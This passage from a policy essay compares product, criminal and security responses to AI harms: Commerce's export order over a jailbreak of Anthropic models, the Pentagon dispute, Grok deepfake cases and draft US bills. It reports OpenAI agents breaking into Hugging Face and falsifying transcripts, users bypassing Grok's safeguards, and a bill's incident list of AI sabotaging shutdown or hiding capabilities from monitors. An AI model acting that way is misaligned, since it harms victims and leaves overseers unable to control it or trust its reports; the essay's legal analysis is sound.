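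### Kessler's defence and the objections in Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do.

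Kessler was describing normal practice. The August 2022 letter to Nvidia shows why BIS wants a fast route, since a chipmaker with weeks of warning could ship its stock to China. But Commerce followed the Nvidia letter with a general rule, and it never did so after its June letter to Anthropic. The argument for speed is also much stronger for goods that a buyer can keep than for a service that the developer can switch off at any moment.

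The objections came from both parties. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against one standard. They also asked whether anyone had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more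 regulation "equates to more national security".

### How a product regulator would have handled the flaw

The table compares the June order with the Consumer Product Safety Commission's procedure and the EU's general rules for regulators who police dangerous products. The comparison is hypothetical because a chatbot probably falls outside the commission's jurisdiction.

| | Commerce's June order | US Consumer Product Safety Commission | EU market surveillance authorities |
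|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None known before the day of the order, which took effect at once | Staff raise the hazard with the company first; in an emergency they ask a judge for an injunction | At least 10 working days for the company to respond, unless the matter is too urgent |
| Evidence | The letter gave no specifics, and officials described the jailbreak orally | Staff must prove the hazard at a hearing if the company contests it | The decision must state its exact grounds |
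| Remedy | A licence for every foreign user of both models | Repair, replacement or refund | A proportionate measure, starting with correction |
| Appeal | No set procedure; a lawsuit only on limited grounds | To the commissioners, then a federal court | National courts, and the decision must explain how to appeal |

If EU rules had applied, a response period of ten working days beginning on 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Commerce let Mythos return. In that time Anthropic could have shown the regulator that weaker models reproduced Amazon's results. The regulator might then have ordered the new classifier without a shutdown, or ordered nothing. If the regulator had believed a serious attack was imminent, it could have used the urgency exception, but it would still have had to hear the company soon afterwards.

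Tesla's Autopilot recall is a close precedent because it also concerned a safeguard that users could get around. The US road safety agency began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it had hit parked emergency vehicles, and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent the fix as a software update, so owners could keep driving. A few months later the agency opened another investigation into whether the fix worked. The process gave Tesla notice, evidence and a proportionate remedy, but it took 28 months, which is a long time for an AI model that may be obsolete within a year.

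A product regulator would also have asked how much harm the safeguard prevented, as jurors do under the risk-utility test. If an attacker can get the same help from Haiku or Kimi, Fable's refusal prevents almost no harm, however bad the attack. On the published evidence, a regulator would probably have found the flaw minor. But product regulators seldom have intelligence about a foreign military's plans, and they aren't set up to weigh it.

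### Voluntary testing, the task force and the Accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before the letter, also sets up a voluntary system for testing models before release. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before launch and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Security officials had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks that determine which models the system covers. The order says that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

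Kessler's testimony makes the system sound less voluntary. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they don't follow the order's pathway. Lutnick similarly wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to the Miami Herald. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. There is a good argument for testing dangerous models before release, and Anthropic has offered more testing. But if the government makes testing compulsory by threatening to send a letter, developers cannot tell in advance what would count as passing.

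Later measures also made security officials responsible for AI safety. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The director coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general power to regulate companies, so the task force has to rely on their agreement or on other departments' powers.

So far the White House has relied on voluntary commitments, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The White House said on 3 December that all six would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies will be choosing auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. Auditing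 is also used in product certification and corporate finance. Auditors normally report to the company that pays them, and the Accord will be more useful to outsiders if someone else also receives the reports.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's other dispute with the government in 2026 was over how the Defense Department could use Claude, and involved no jailbreak, incident or injury. Judge Rita Lin recounts it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

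On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

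The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the resulting cases have so far produced opposite results. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, because the statute is aimed at covert acts and Anthropic had openly disagreed about a contract. She also found that the government had punished the company for its speech without first giving it a chance to respond.

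The government had thin evidence that Anthropic was a national security threat. Its only justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable its models during a military operation, but the company gave uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

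Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, a standard that is easier for the government to meet. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

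Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case. Unless the full court reverses the panel's decision, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one statute even though Lin has barred it from doing so under the other.

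The best argument for the Pentagon is Thayer's (2026) practical objection, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander has reason to avoid a supplier whose terms might rule out a mission. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so the objection supports ending the contract more than it supports officially naming an American company a security risk. Rao's remark about black boxes is similarly limited, because the concern applies equally to the companies that the Pentagon kept.

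### Speed, secret evidence and foreign reach

Only classifying a model as a security threat allowed a government to act within three days of its release. California took four months to sue OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and a lawsuit does not stop anything by itself. If Amazon's researchers had found a method that unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, an order that took effect the same evening could have prevented a great deal of harm. But acting fast also means acting on less evidence, and a mistake at this scale can do serious harm. The shutdown took Mythos away from partners who were using it to repair important software, which presumably made some systems less safe for two weeks.

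Officials can also act on evidence they can't publish. If an intelligence agency learned of a foreign plan to exploit Fable, it might have to reveal an informant or an intercepted message to prove in open court that the plan existed. Officials can easily abuse this advantage. In the supply-chain case, the government cited national security but filed its entire record publicly, so a need for secrecy could not explain why it had given Anthropic no warning.

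Treating a model as a security threat has the clearest advantage over the other classes when the target is abroad. Lawsuits and arrests seldom reach a foreign state, but the chip export rule may slow a Chinese lab without either. Export control works best where the United States controls something scarce. It controls advanced chips and perhaps the very best models, but it did not control the kind of hacking help described in Amazon's report.

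### Victims, publicity and equal treatment

An export order does not compensate anyone, and customers who lose access to a model have no claim under it. In the hypothetical hospital case, a licence requirement might stop the foreign military from using the chatbot in future, but it would not help the stroke patient. Spencer Fane advises customers to address the risk of suspension in their contracts, because an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages that usually earn a credit but shorter than those that justify ending a contract.

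Treating a harm as a security matter can make compensation harder to get. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The government said the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and said little about the equipment. The government could likewise withhold a developer's test results from a lawsuit if it had used them in a classified evaluation.

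The public learned what the June letter said mainly because journalists obtained copies. The commitments that ended the controls are known only in outline. A rival developer that wanted to avoid Anthropic's mistake would have had to work out what it was from press reports and Anthropic's own posts.

The most serious weakness is unequal treatment, because Commerce can restrict one company by private letter without applying a general standard. Commerce is not known to have restricted any of the other models that reproduced Amazon's results. It also has not announced an export order against OpenAI, whose agents broke into a real company a month later. Anthropic, by contrast, said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable that had led to harm. Part of the explanation is that export controls govern who can obtain a model, and most of OpenAI's agents ran on one that nobody could buy. That doesn't explain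 the treatment of similar models that were on sale. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", because the order had cut off allies along with adversaries.

Anthropic had also been in open conflict with the administration since February. Nothing published shows that the conflict influenced the June order, and the quick settlement suggests that officials wanted the models back in use. But when the evidence is secret and the standard is unstated, neither the government nor a company with political enemies can easily show whether the company was singled out.

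## When several authorities pursue the same harm

Almost every kind of authority except export-control offices has acted over the sexual deepfakes that people made with Grok. Regulators, prosecutors, state attorneys general and victims have all opened cases, largely over images from the same few weeks.

In December 2025, X built Grok's image editor into its social network. This let a stranger take an ordinary photo from someone else's post, turn it into a sexual image and circulate it on the same site, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI developed Grok, and X distributed it. Both now belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has renamed the xAI companies SpaceX Super Intelligence, but regulators still treat developing the model and running the platform as separate activities.

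X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026 it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). The same day, Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. To apply that rule, Grok has to recognise when an image shows a real person, which should be easiest when the user has just supplied a photograph from somebody's account.

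The restrictions worked only partly. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still available on Grok's own platform.

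### How many images

The two best-known estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted are based on similar totals and differ mainly in which images are counted. The New York Times found that Grok's account had posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. The group classed 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised images of women, men or children, which implies about 3 million across the full set.

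The group's estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition adds more uncertainty, because the group counted people in underwear and swimwear and did not establish whether they had consented or whether the original photo was already revealing. The estimates are therefore good evidence that Grok made sexualised images on a very large scale, but they do not show how many were illegal.

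### The proceedings

Of the three classes, online-safety and data-protection rules come closest to product law, because the regulator asks whether a company built adequate safeguards. The fit is imperfect because nobody has to prove an injury. All dates in the table are in 2026.

| Proceeding | Class | Target | Documents demanded | Result so far | Change to Grok that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
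| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator: 12 January | Online safety | X | Binding information requests | Narrower case since 14 October; no findings | Editing limits two days later; further limits by October |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK: 3 February | Data protection | X and xAI | Evidence on legal basis, design and safeguards | No decision announced | None announced |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland: 17 February | Data protection | X | Not published | No decision announced | None announced on deepfakes |
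| European Commission: 26 January | Online safety | X | Internal documents on Grok, which X must keep until the end of the year | No decision announced | None announced; the editing limits came first |
| Paris prosecutor: deepfakes added in January | Crime | X, xAI, Musk and former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino | Material seized in a raid on 3 February | Prosecutor has asked judges for charges | None publicly linked |
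| California attorney general: 14 January | Consumer protection and other state law | xAI | Proof of corrective steps, within five days | Cease-and-desist letter of 16 January | Editing limits announced the day the inquiry opened |
| Virginia and Oregon: 23 November | Consumer protection | SpaceX, X and xAI | Discovery still to come | Pending | None announced |
| Victims' suits: from January | Product defect, negligence, nuisance | xAI | Discovery | No final judgment reported | None publicly linked |
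| xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair: January | Contract | A user who says Grok made deepfakes of her | None reported | No final judgment reported | None |

The limits of 14 January cannot be attributed to any single authority. Ofcom had opened its case two days earlier, California announced an inquiry that day, and Malaysia and Indonesia had already announced temporary bans. European regulators had also been pressing the company, but the European Commission opened its formal case only afterwards, and an official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Publicity and the threat of being shut out of whole countries seem to have worked faster than any formal decision.

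### What the cases allege

The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks before deploying Grok in the EU, as Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). It can therefore concentrate on what X knew and did before the launch, without having to show that a particular image was illegal.

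Virginia and Oregon both allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. Its complaint says that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards is itself an unlawful trade practice, which resembles a design-defect claim but doesn't require an injured customer.

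Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. Popular AI reports that Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic counted separately. A hundred violations would then cost at most $2.5 million in Oregon and, if Virginia counted the same way, $250,000 there. An order to redesign the image editor would probably matter more to SpaceX than either penalty.

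In Paris, prosecutors say the companies and their managers helped commit crimes. Beccuau (2026), the Paris prosecutor, listed nine suspected offences when her office opened a judicial investigation on 6 May. They include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, distributing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented, and denial of crimes against humanity by Grok. Her office asked the investigating judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the French step closest to a charge. X has called the allegations "baseless". Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors also linked possible offences to a stock-market listing planned for June. To prove that link, prosecutors would need evidence of motive as well as the images.

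Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January. She alleged that Grok had made explicit images of her, including one based on a photo taken when she was 14, and had continued after she objected. She called Grok an unreasonably dangerous product and a public nuisance. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. This contract claim has no bearing on whether Grok was safe, and it couldn't apply to most of the other victims, since someone whose photo a stranger altered may never have agreed to Grok's terms.

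### A different culprit in each class

A user typed each request, xAI's model generated the image, and X distributed it. Criminal law applies first to the user, online-safety law applies first to the platform, and product and data-protection law can apply to the developer. X also pointed first to users. Its safety team said on 23 November that people had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company had tightened its protections and was working with police.

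X's defence is a good answer to some individual images, but it is harder to reconcile with the Times estimate, which works out at 200,000 sexualised images a day. If most of the requests for those images broke X's rules, the safeguards can hardly have been working. Otherwise, the problem was what the rules permitted, and few users had to get around the safeguards.

Blaming the user does not clear X or xAI, because the harm needed all three. The distinction between the two companies mainly affects which laws apply, as Ofcom's case shows. It protects little money, since SpaceX owns both.

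### Why Ofcom investigated X and not xAI

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. When someone makes an image with Grok on X and posts it there, other users can encounter it, so X must assess that risk and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because someone can make an image there without sharing it with other users. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

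This left a considerable gap, because the person in the picture suffers much the same violation whichever interface the user typed into. Two other laws partly fill it. One, in force since 6 February, makes it a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one, which covers the user. The other is data protection law, which applies because turning a photograph of a real person into a sexual image is a use of personal data. Under that law, the ICO (2026) is investigating X and xAI over the development and deployment of Grok, and it can examine technical design choices that Ofcom cannot.

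By 14 October, nine months into its case, Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about children's access, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. Ofcom is still investigating illegal images and can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

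### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 creates a crime for the person who posts an intimate image and a removal duty for the platform that hosts it. In a case about a deepfake of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern;
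- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image is of a child. For an image of a child, the prosecutor must show a purpose such as humiliating the child or gratifying someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish is also a crime. The first conviction under the act came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty.

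The definition of a deepfake covers only images that look authentic to a reasonable person and show sexual conduct or specified naked parts of the body. Most of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious are probably outside it, however humiliating. A defendant might also argue that nobody would think a picture was authentic if Grok's own account had posted it. That argument is weak if the definition concerns only how the image looks, since copies circulate without the account's name.

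When Grok replies publicly, the user asks for the image but X's own account posts it. Prosecutors could probably still charge the user with wilfully causing the post, but a case against the company would again require that somebody there knew about the image.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms built around user content have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that it is not consensual and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could in theory owe about $53 million.

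The duty helps victims only after they have found the picture, and a slightly altered copy may need a new request. So the explicit deepfakes reported on Grok's platform in June, weeks after the duty began, do not by themselves show a breach. The standalone app may not count as a covered platform, much as in Britain. Platforms will probably also remove too much, because they have only two days to decide. Civil-liberties groups object that the act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith but gives the person who posted it no procedure for appeal.

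### When a deepfake becomes a security matter

Security officials are generally concerned with deepfakes that could mislead a government or that have a foreign state behind them. Neither condition is closely related to how badly a deepfake harms the person it depicts.

In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The impostor contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The State Department said in a cable that the aim was probably to obtain information or access to accounts, and told diplomats to warn their contacts. No government has publicly named the culprit, but the department treated the episode as a security problem because a foreign minister might have revealed information to the impostor. Governments can also respond with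 sanctions, as the US Treasury did in December 2024 against a Moscow organisation over AI-generated election disinformation.

The Paris investigation was initially closer to a security matter than it is now. According to DW, it opened in January 2025 after a French lawmaker complained that X's algorithm might be distorting public debate and enabling foreign interference. Prosecutors later added Grok's Holocaust denial and the sexual deepfakes. The interference allegation concerned how X ranked posts, so it is no reason to treat the deepfakes themselves as a security threat.

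### Preserving evidence

In US courts, a company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If electronic records are lost, a judge can tell jurors to assume they were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a felony with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Regulators can also order a company to keep specific records. On 8 January the European Commission told X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, so the Commission will need to extend that order soon if the case continues.

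The product itself is the hardest evidence to preserve. X was right to change Grok in January, but finding out what Grok would have done on 2 January requires the old model with its filters and instructions. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts it controlled. Those tests could show whether the new limits worked, but not what Grok's editor had allowed at the peak.

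US evidence law generally bars a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove negligence or a defect, so a company need not leave a fault in place for fear that repairing it will look like an admission. Sexual images of children need separate handling because possessing them is a crime, even for a victim's lawyer. When online providers report material to the national clearinghouse, they must preserve it for a year. In criminal cases, the images stay with the police or the court.

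### Pausing a civil case

A US judge may pause a lawsuit while prosecutors pursue the same facts, but the Constitution doesn't usually require it. In Keating v. Office of Thrift Supervision (1995), a federal appeals court told judges to weigh the plaintiff's interest in speed against the burden on the defendant, and to consider the interests of the court, people outside the case and the public. Defendants have the strongest argument for a pause after an indictment. Before then, a pause would delay the victims' lawsuit for a prosecution that may never happen.

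An executive who testifies in the civil case may give the prosecutor evidence, but refusing to testify can lose the civil case, because civil jurors may hold silence against a party. French procedure avoids some of this conflict by letting victims claim compensation within the criminal case. People whose images circulated on X could therefore benefit from the Paris investigation without paying for a separate inquiry, although they would have to wait for it.

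### Sharing documents between agencies

US authorities can use evidence from a civil case in a criminal one more easily than they can do the reverse. In United States v. Kordel (1970), the Food and Drug Administration sent written questions to a company in a civil case and then recommended charges against its officers. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions, partly because the government had not brought the civil case just to gather evidence for a prosecution. In United States v. Sells Engineering (1983), the Court held that even the Justice Department's civil lawyers need a judge's permission to use grand jury material in civil cases.

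Regulators usually need a legal basis for passing on what a company has told them, and companies contest it. X went to court in Ireland over the media regulator's decision to refer information to its own supervisory team (The Irish Times, *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of 'kicking the can down the road'*, 2026). In October the High Court rejected an X challenge to how the regulator handles user complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026). X could make the same arguments in the Grok cases, although neither dispute was about deepfakes.

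Sharing across borders also depends on politics. In April the US Justice Department refused to help the Paris investigation. In a letter reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited by Reuters, it accused France of trying to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions". That objection is somewhat persuasive against demands for X's ranking algorithm, but much less so against an inquiry into sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect if they depict real, identifiable children. Musk did not attend his interview in Paris that month. Lawfare contrasts this with the case of Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, a French citizen who was arrested in 2024 after flying into the city.

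### Secrecy claims

A company can usually refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers. But if it shows a privileged report to one agency, most US appeals courts hold that it has given up the privilege against everyone else, including people suing it. Volunteering such a report to show good faith, as a firm facing one regulator might, is therefore a serious risk for a firm facing ten. Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a judge can limit disclosure to the other side's lawyers and experts.

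Agencies also withhold information from the public. On 7 January, someone asked Ofcom for records of its urgent contact with X about Grok. Ofcom withheld information about X under an absolute exemption, which requires no weighing of the public interest in disclosure, according to its reply to a similar request. Companies probably cooperate more readily under such a rule, but the public then has to trust both the company's answers and the regulator's interpretation of them.

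### The Hugging Face inquiries

A smaller group of authorities has responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley and Alabama's attorney general are investigating OpenAI, and California has sued the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that wrote to demand transparency, and the nonprofit LASST has filed its own civil suit.

For these cases OpenAI needs to preserve the internal research model, which it has locked away, and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it tested without the usual classifiers. It also needs to keep both the authentic transcripts and the ones the agents falsified, because the falsification is itself evidence. OpenAI would have a weak argument for pausing California's suit, because nobody has announced criminal charges.

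The three inquiries have very different powers. Hawley, writing as a single senator, can only request information, and would need a committee's authority to issue a subpoena. Alabama can investigate possible breaches of its own consumer law, but it would need a connection to people in Alabama. California has sued, so it can obtain evidence through discovery, and the other two may learn most by reading what California files. The states could agree to share confidential documents with each other. OpenAI would be more cautious about giving such documents to Congress, which doesn't consider itself bound by attorney-client privilege and can publish what it receives.

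OpenAI has also shown outside researchers unredacted transcripts, which weakens any argument it makes to California that the same transcripts are too sensitive for a court to see under a protective order. It has a stronger case for withholding details of flaws that have not been fixed.

### What overlap gains and what it costs

The best argument for several cases is that each law leaves out a different part of the harm. Ofcom cannot act against the standalone Grok app, but the ICO can. The Take It Down Act probably doesn't cover a bikini picture, but an attorney general can still challenge what X told people about its safeguards. If a single agency had been in charge, no other authority could have covered what its law left out, and X would have had to persuade only that agency that the January limits were enough.

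However, nearly a year of overlapping work has produced no announced final decision against X or xAI over the deepfakes. Part of the delay comes from fair procedure rather than overlap, since Ofcom must publish provisional findings and hear X's reply before it decides. Ofcom also has no fast way to impose interim measures. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) says that getting an interim court order takes similar evidence to getting a full one, and suggests letting Ofcom itself require urgent action. The European Commission can already order interim measures but has not announced any against Grok, so a new power might change less than Ofcom hopes.

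Collecting the money is slower still. Ireland's data-protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay it. Quiet requests can work much faster. In November the same regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information gathered by its agent Grok Bot, and X confirmed that it had paused, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

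The penalties could also add up to more than any legislature intended. Ofcom could fine a hypothetical company with £10 billion in worldwide revenue up to £1 billion. The European Commission could fine it up to £600 million, and the British and Irish data-protection regulators up to £400 million each, for a total of £2.4 billion over one set of images. EU law generally forbids punishing the same conduct twice, but the EU's top court has allowed two sets of proceedings where the authorities coordinate and the combined penalty is proportionate. That rule does not bind Ofcom or American states.

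Conflicting demands have so far been a smaller problem than one might expect. A victim may want an image deleted while an investigator wants it kept, but X can remove it from public view and keep a restricted copy, subject to the special rules for images of children. Stricter age checks are harder to reconcile with privacy law because they require more personal data. Ireland's media regulator opened a case on X's age checks in September (The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026)), a month before Ofcom closed its own work on the subject. The two regulators could still disagree about which checks are adequate. Different laws can also lead to different products. Musk wrote in January that the nudity Grok allows would vary by region, so a woman's protection may depend on where the person altering her picture lives.

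Of the drawbacks of parallel cases, the company's silence hurts victims most. A statement that helps X in Virginia, such as a detailed account of how it strengthened its filters, could help the Paris prosecutor show what its managers knew beforehand, so any competent lawyer would advise the company to say as little as possible to everyone. X responded publicly to the two state suits with a short statement from its safety team that blamed users. The company did not say how many images Grok had made or how many people the company had warned.

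## Choosing a class when writing a new law

Most of the cases so far rely on statutes written before any AI agent had broken into a company. Members of the US Congress now want to write new ones, and each drafter has to decide whether to treat the next break-in as a faulty product, a crime or a security threat. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored both a product bill and a criminal bill, and he argued for the criminal bill in the language of product law. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents at a hearing he chaired on 30 September, according to Roll Call. He added that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room.

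None of these bills is law as of December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### One bill for each class

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) with Hawley in September 2025. It would settle a disagreement among US judges by defining every AI system as a product. Hawley argued in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) that if parents can sue the maker of a toy car when a defect injures their child, they should be able to sue over AI. The bill draws partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators,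 according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would be strictly liable for selling or distributing a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress, so people whose photos others altered with Grok could sue without a bodily injury. The bill would also void terms of service that limit where a victim can sue, such as the clause xAI invoked against Ashley St. Clair. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced, with no further action.

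The AI Agent Accountability Act takes the criminal approach. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking law, which covers intentional break-ins much better than accidental ones. The fullest account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, which describes separate tests for operators and developers:

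- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent hacking.

Both would face criminal and civil liability, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so.

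Two House members, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It treats a dangerous AI system as a matter for Homeland Security. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year and used more than $100 million of computing power to develop it. They would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report any of these incidents:

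- The system sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Only the second of these requires harm, so on paper this reporting duty is much broader than the one in California's SB 53. After an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company under such an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify its users and confirm that it has complied. The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders.

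Anthropic would have had more procedural protection under this bill than it had in June. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the department doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page.

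### Bills that rely on standards and vetting

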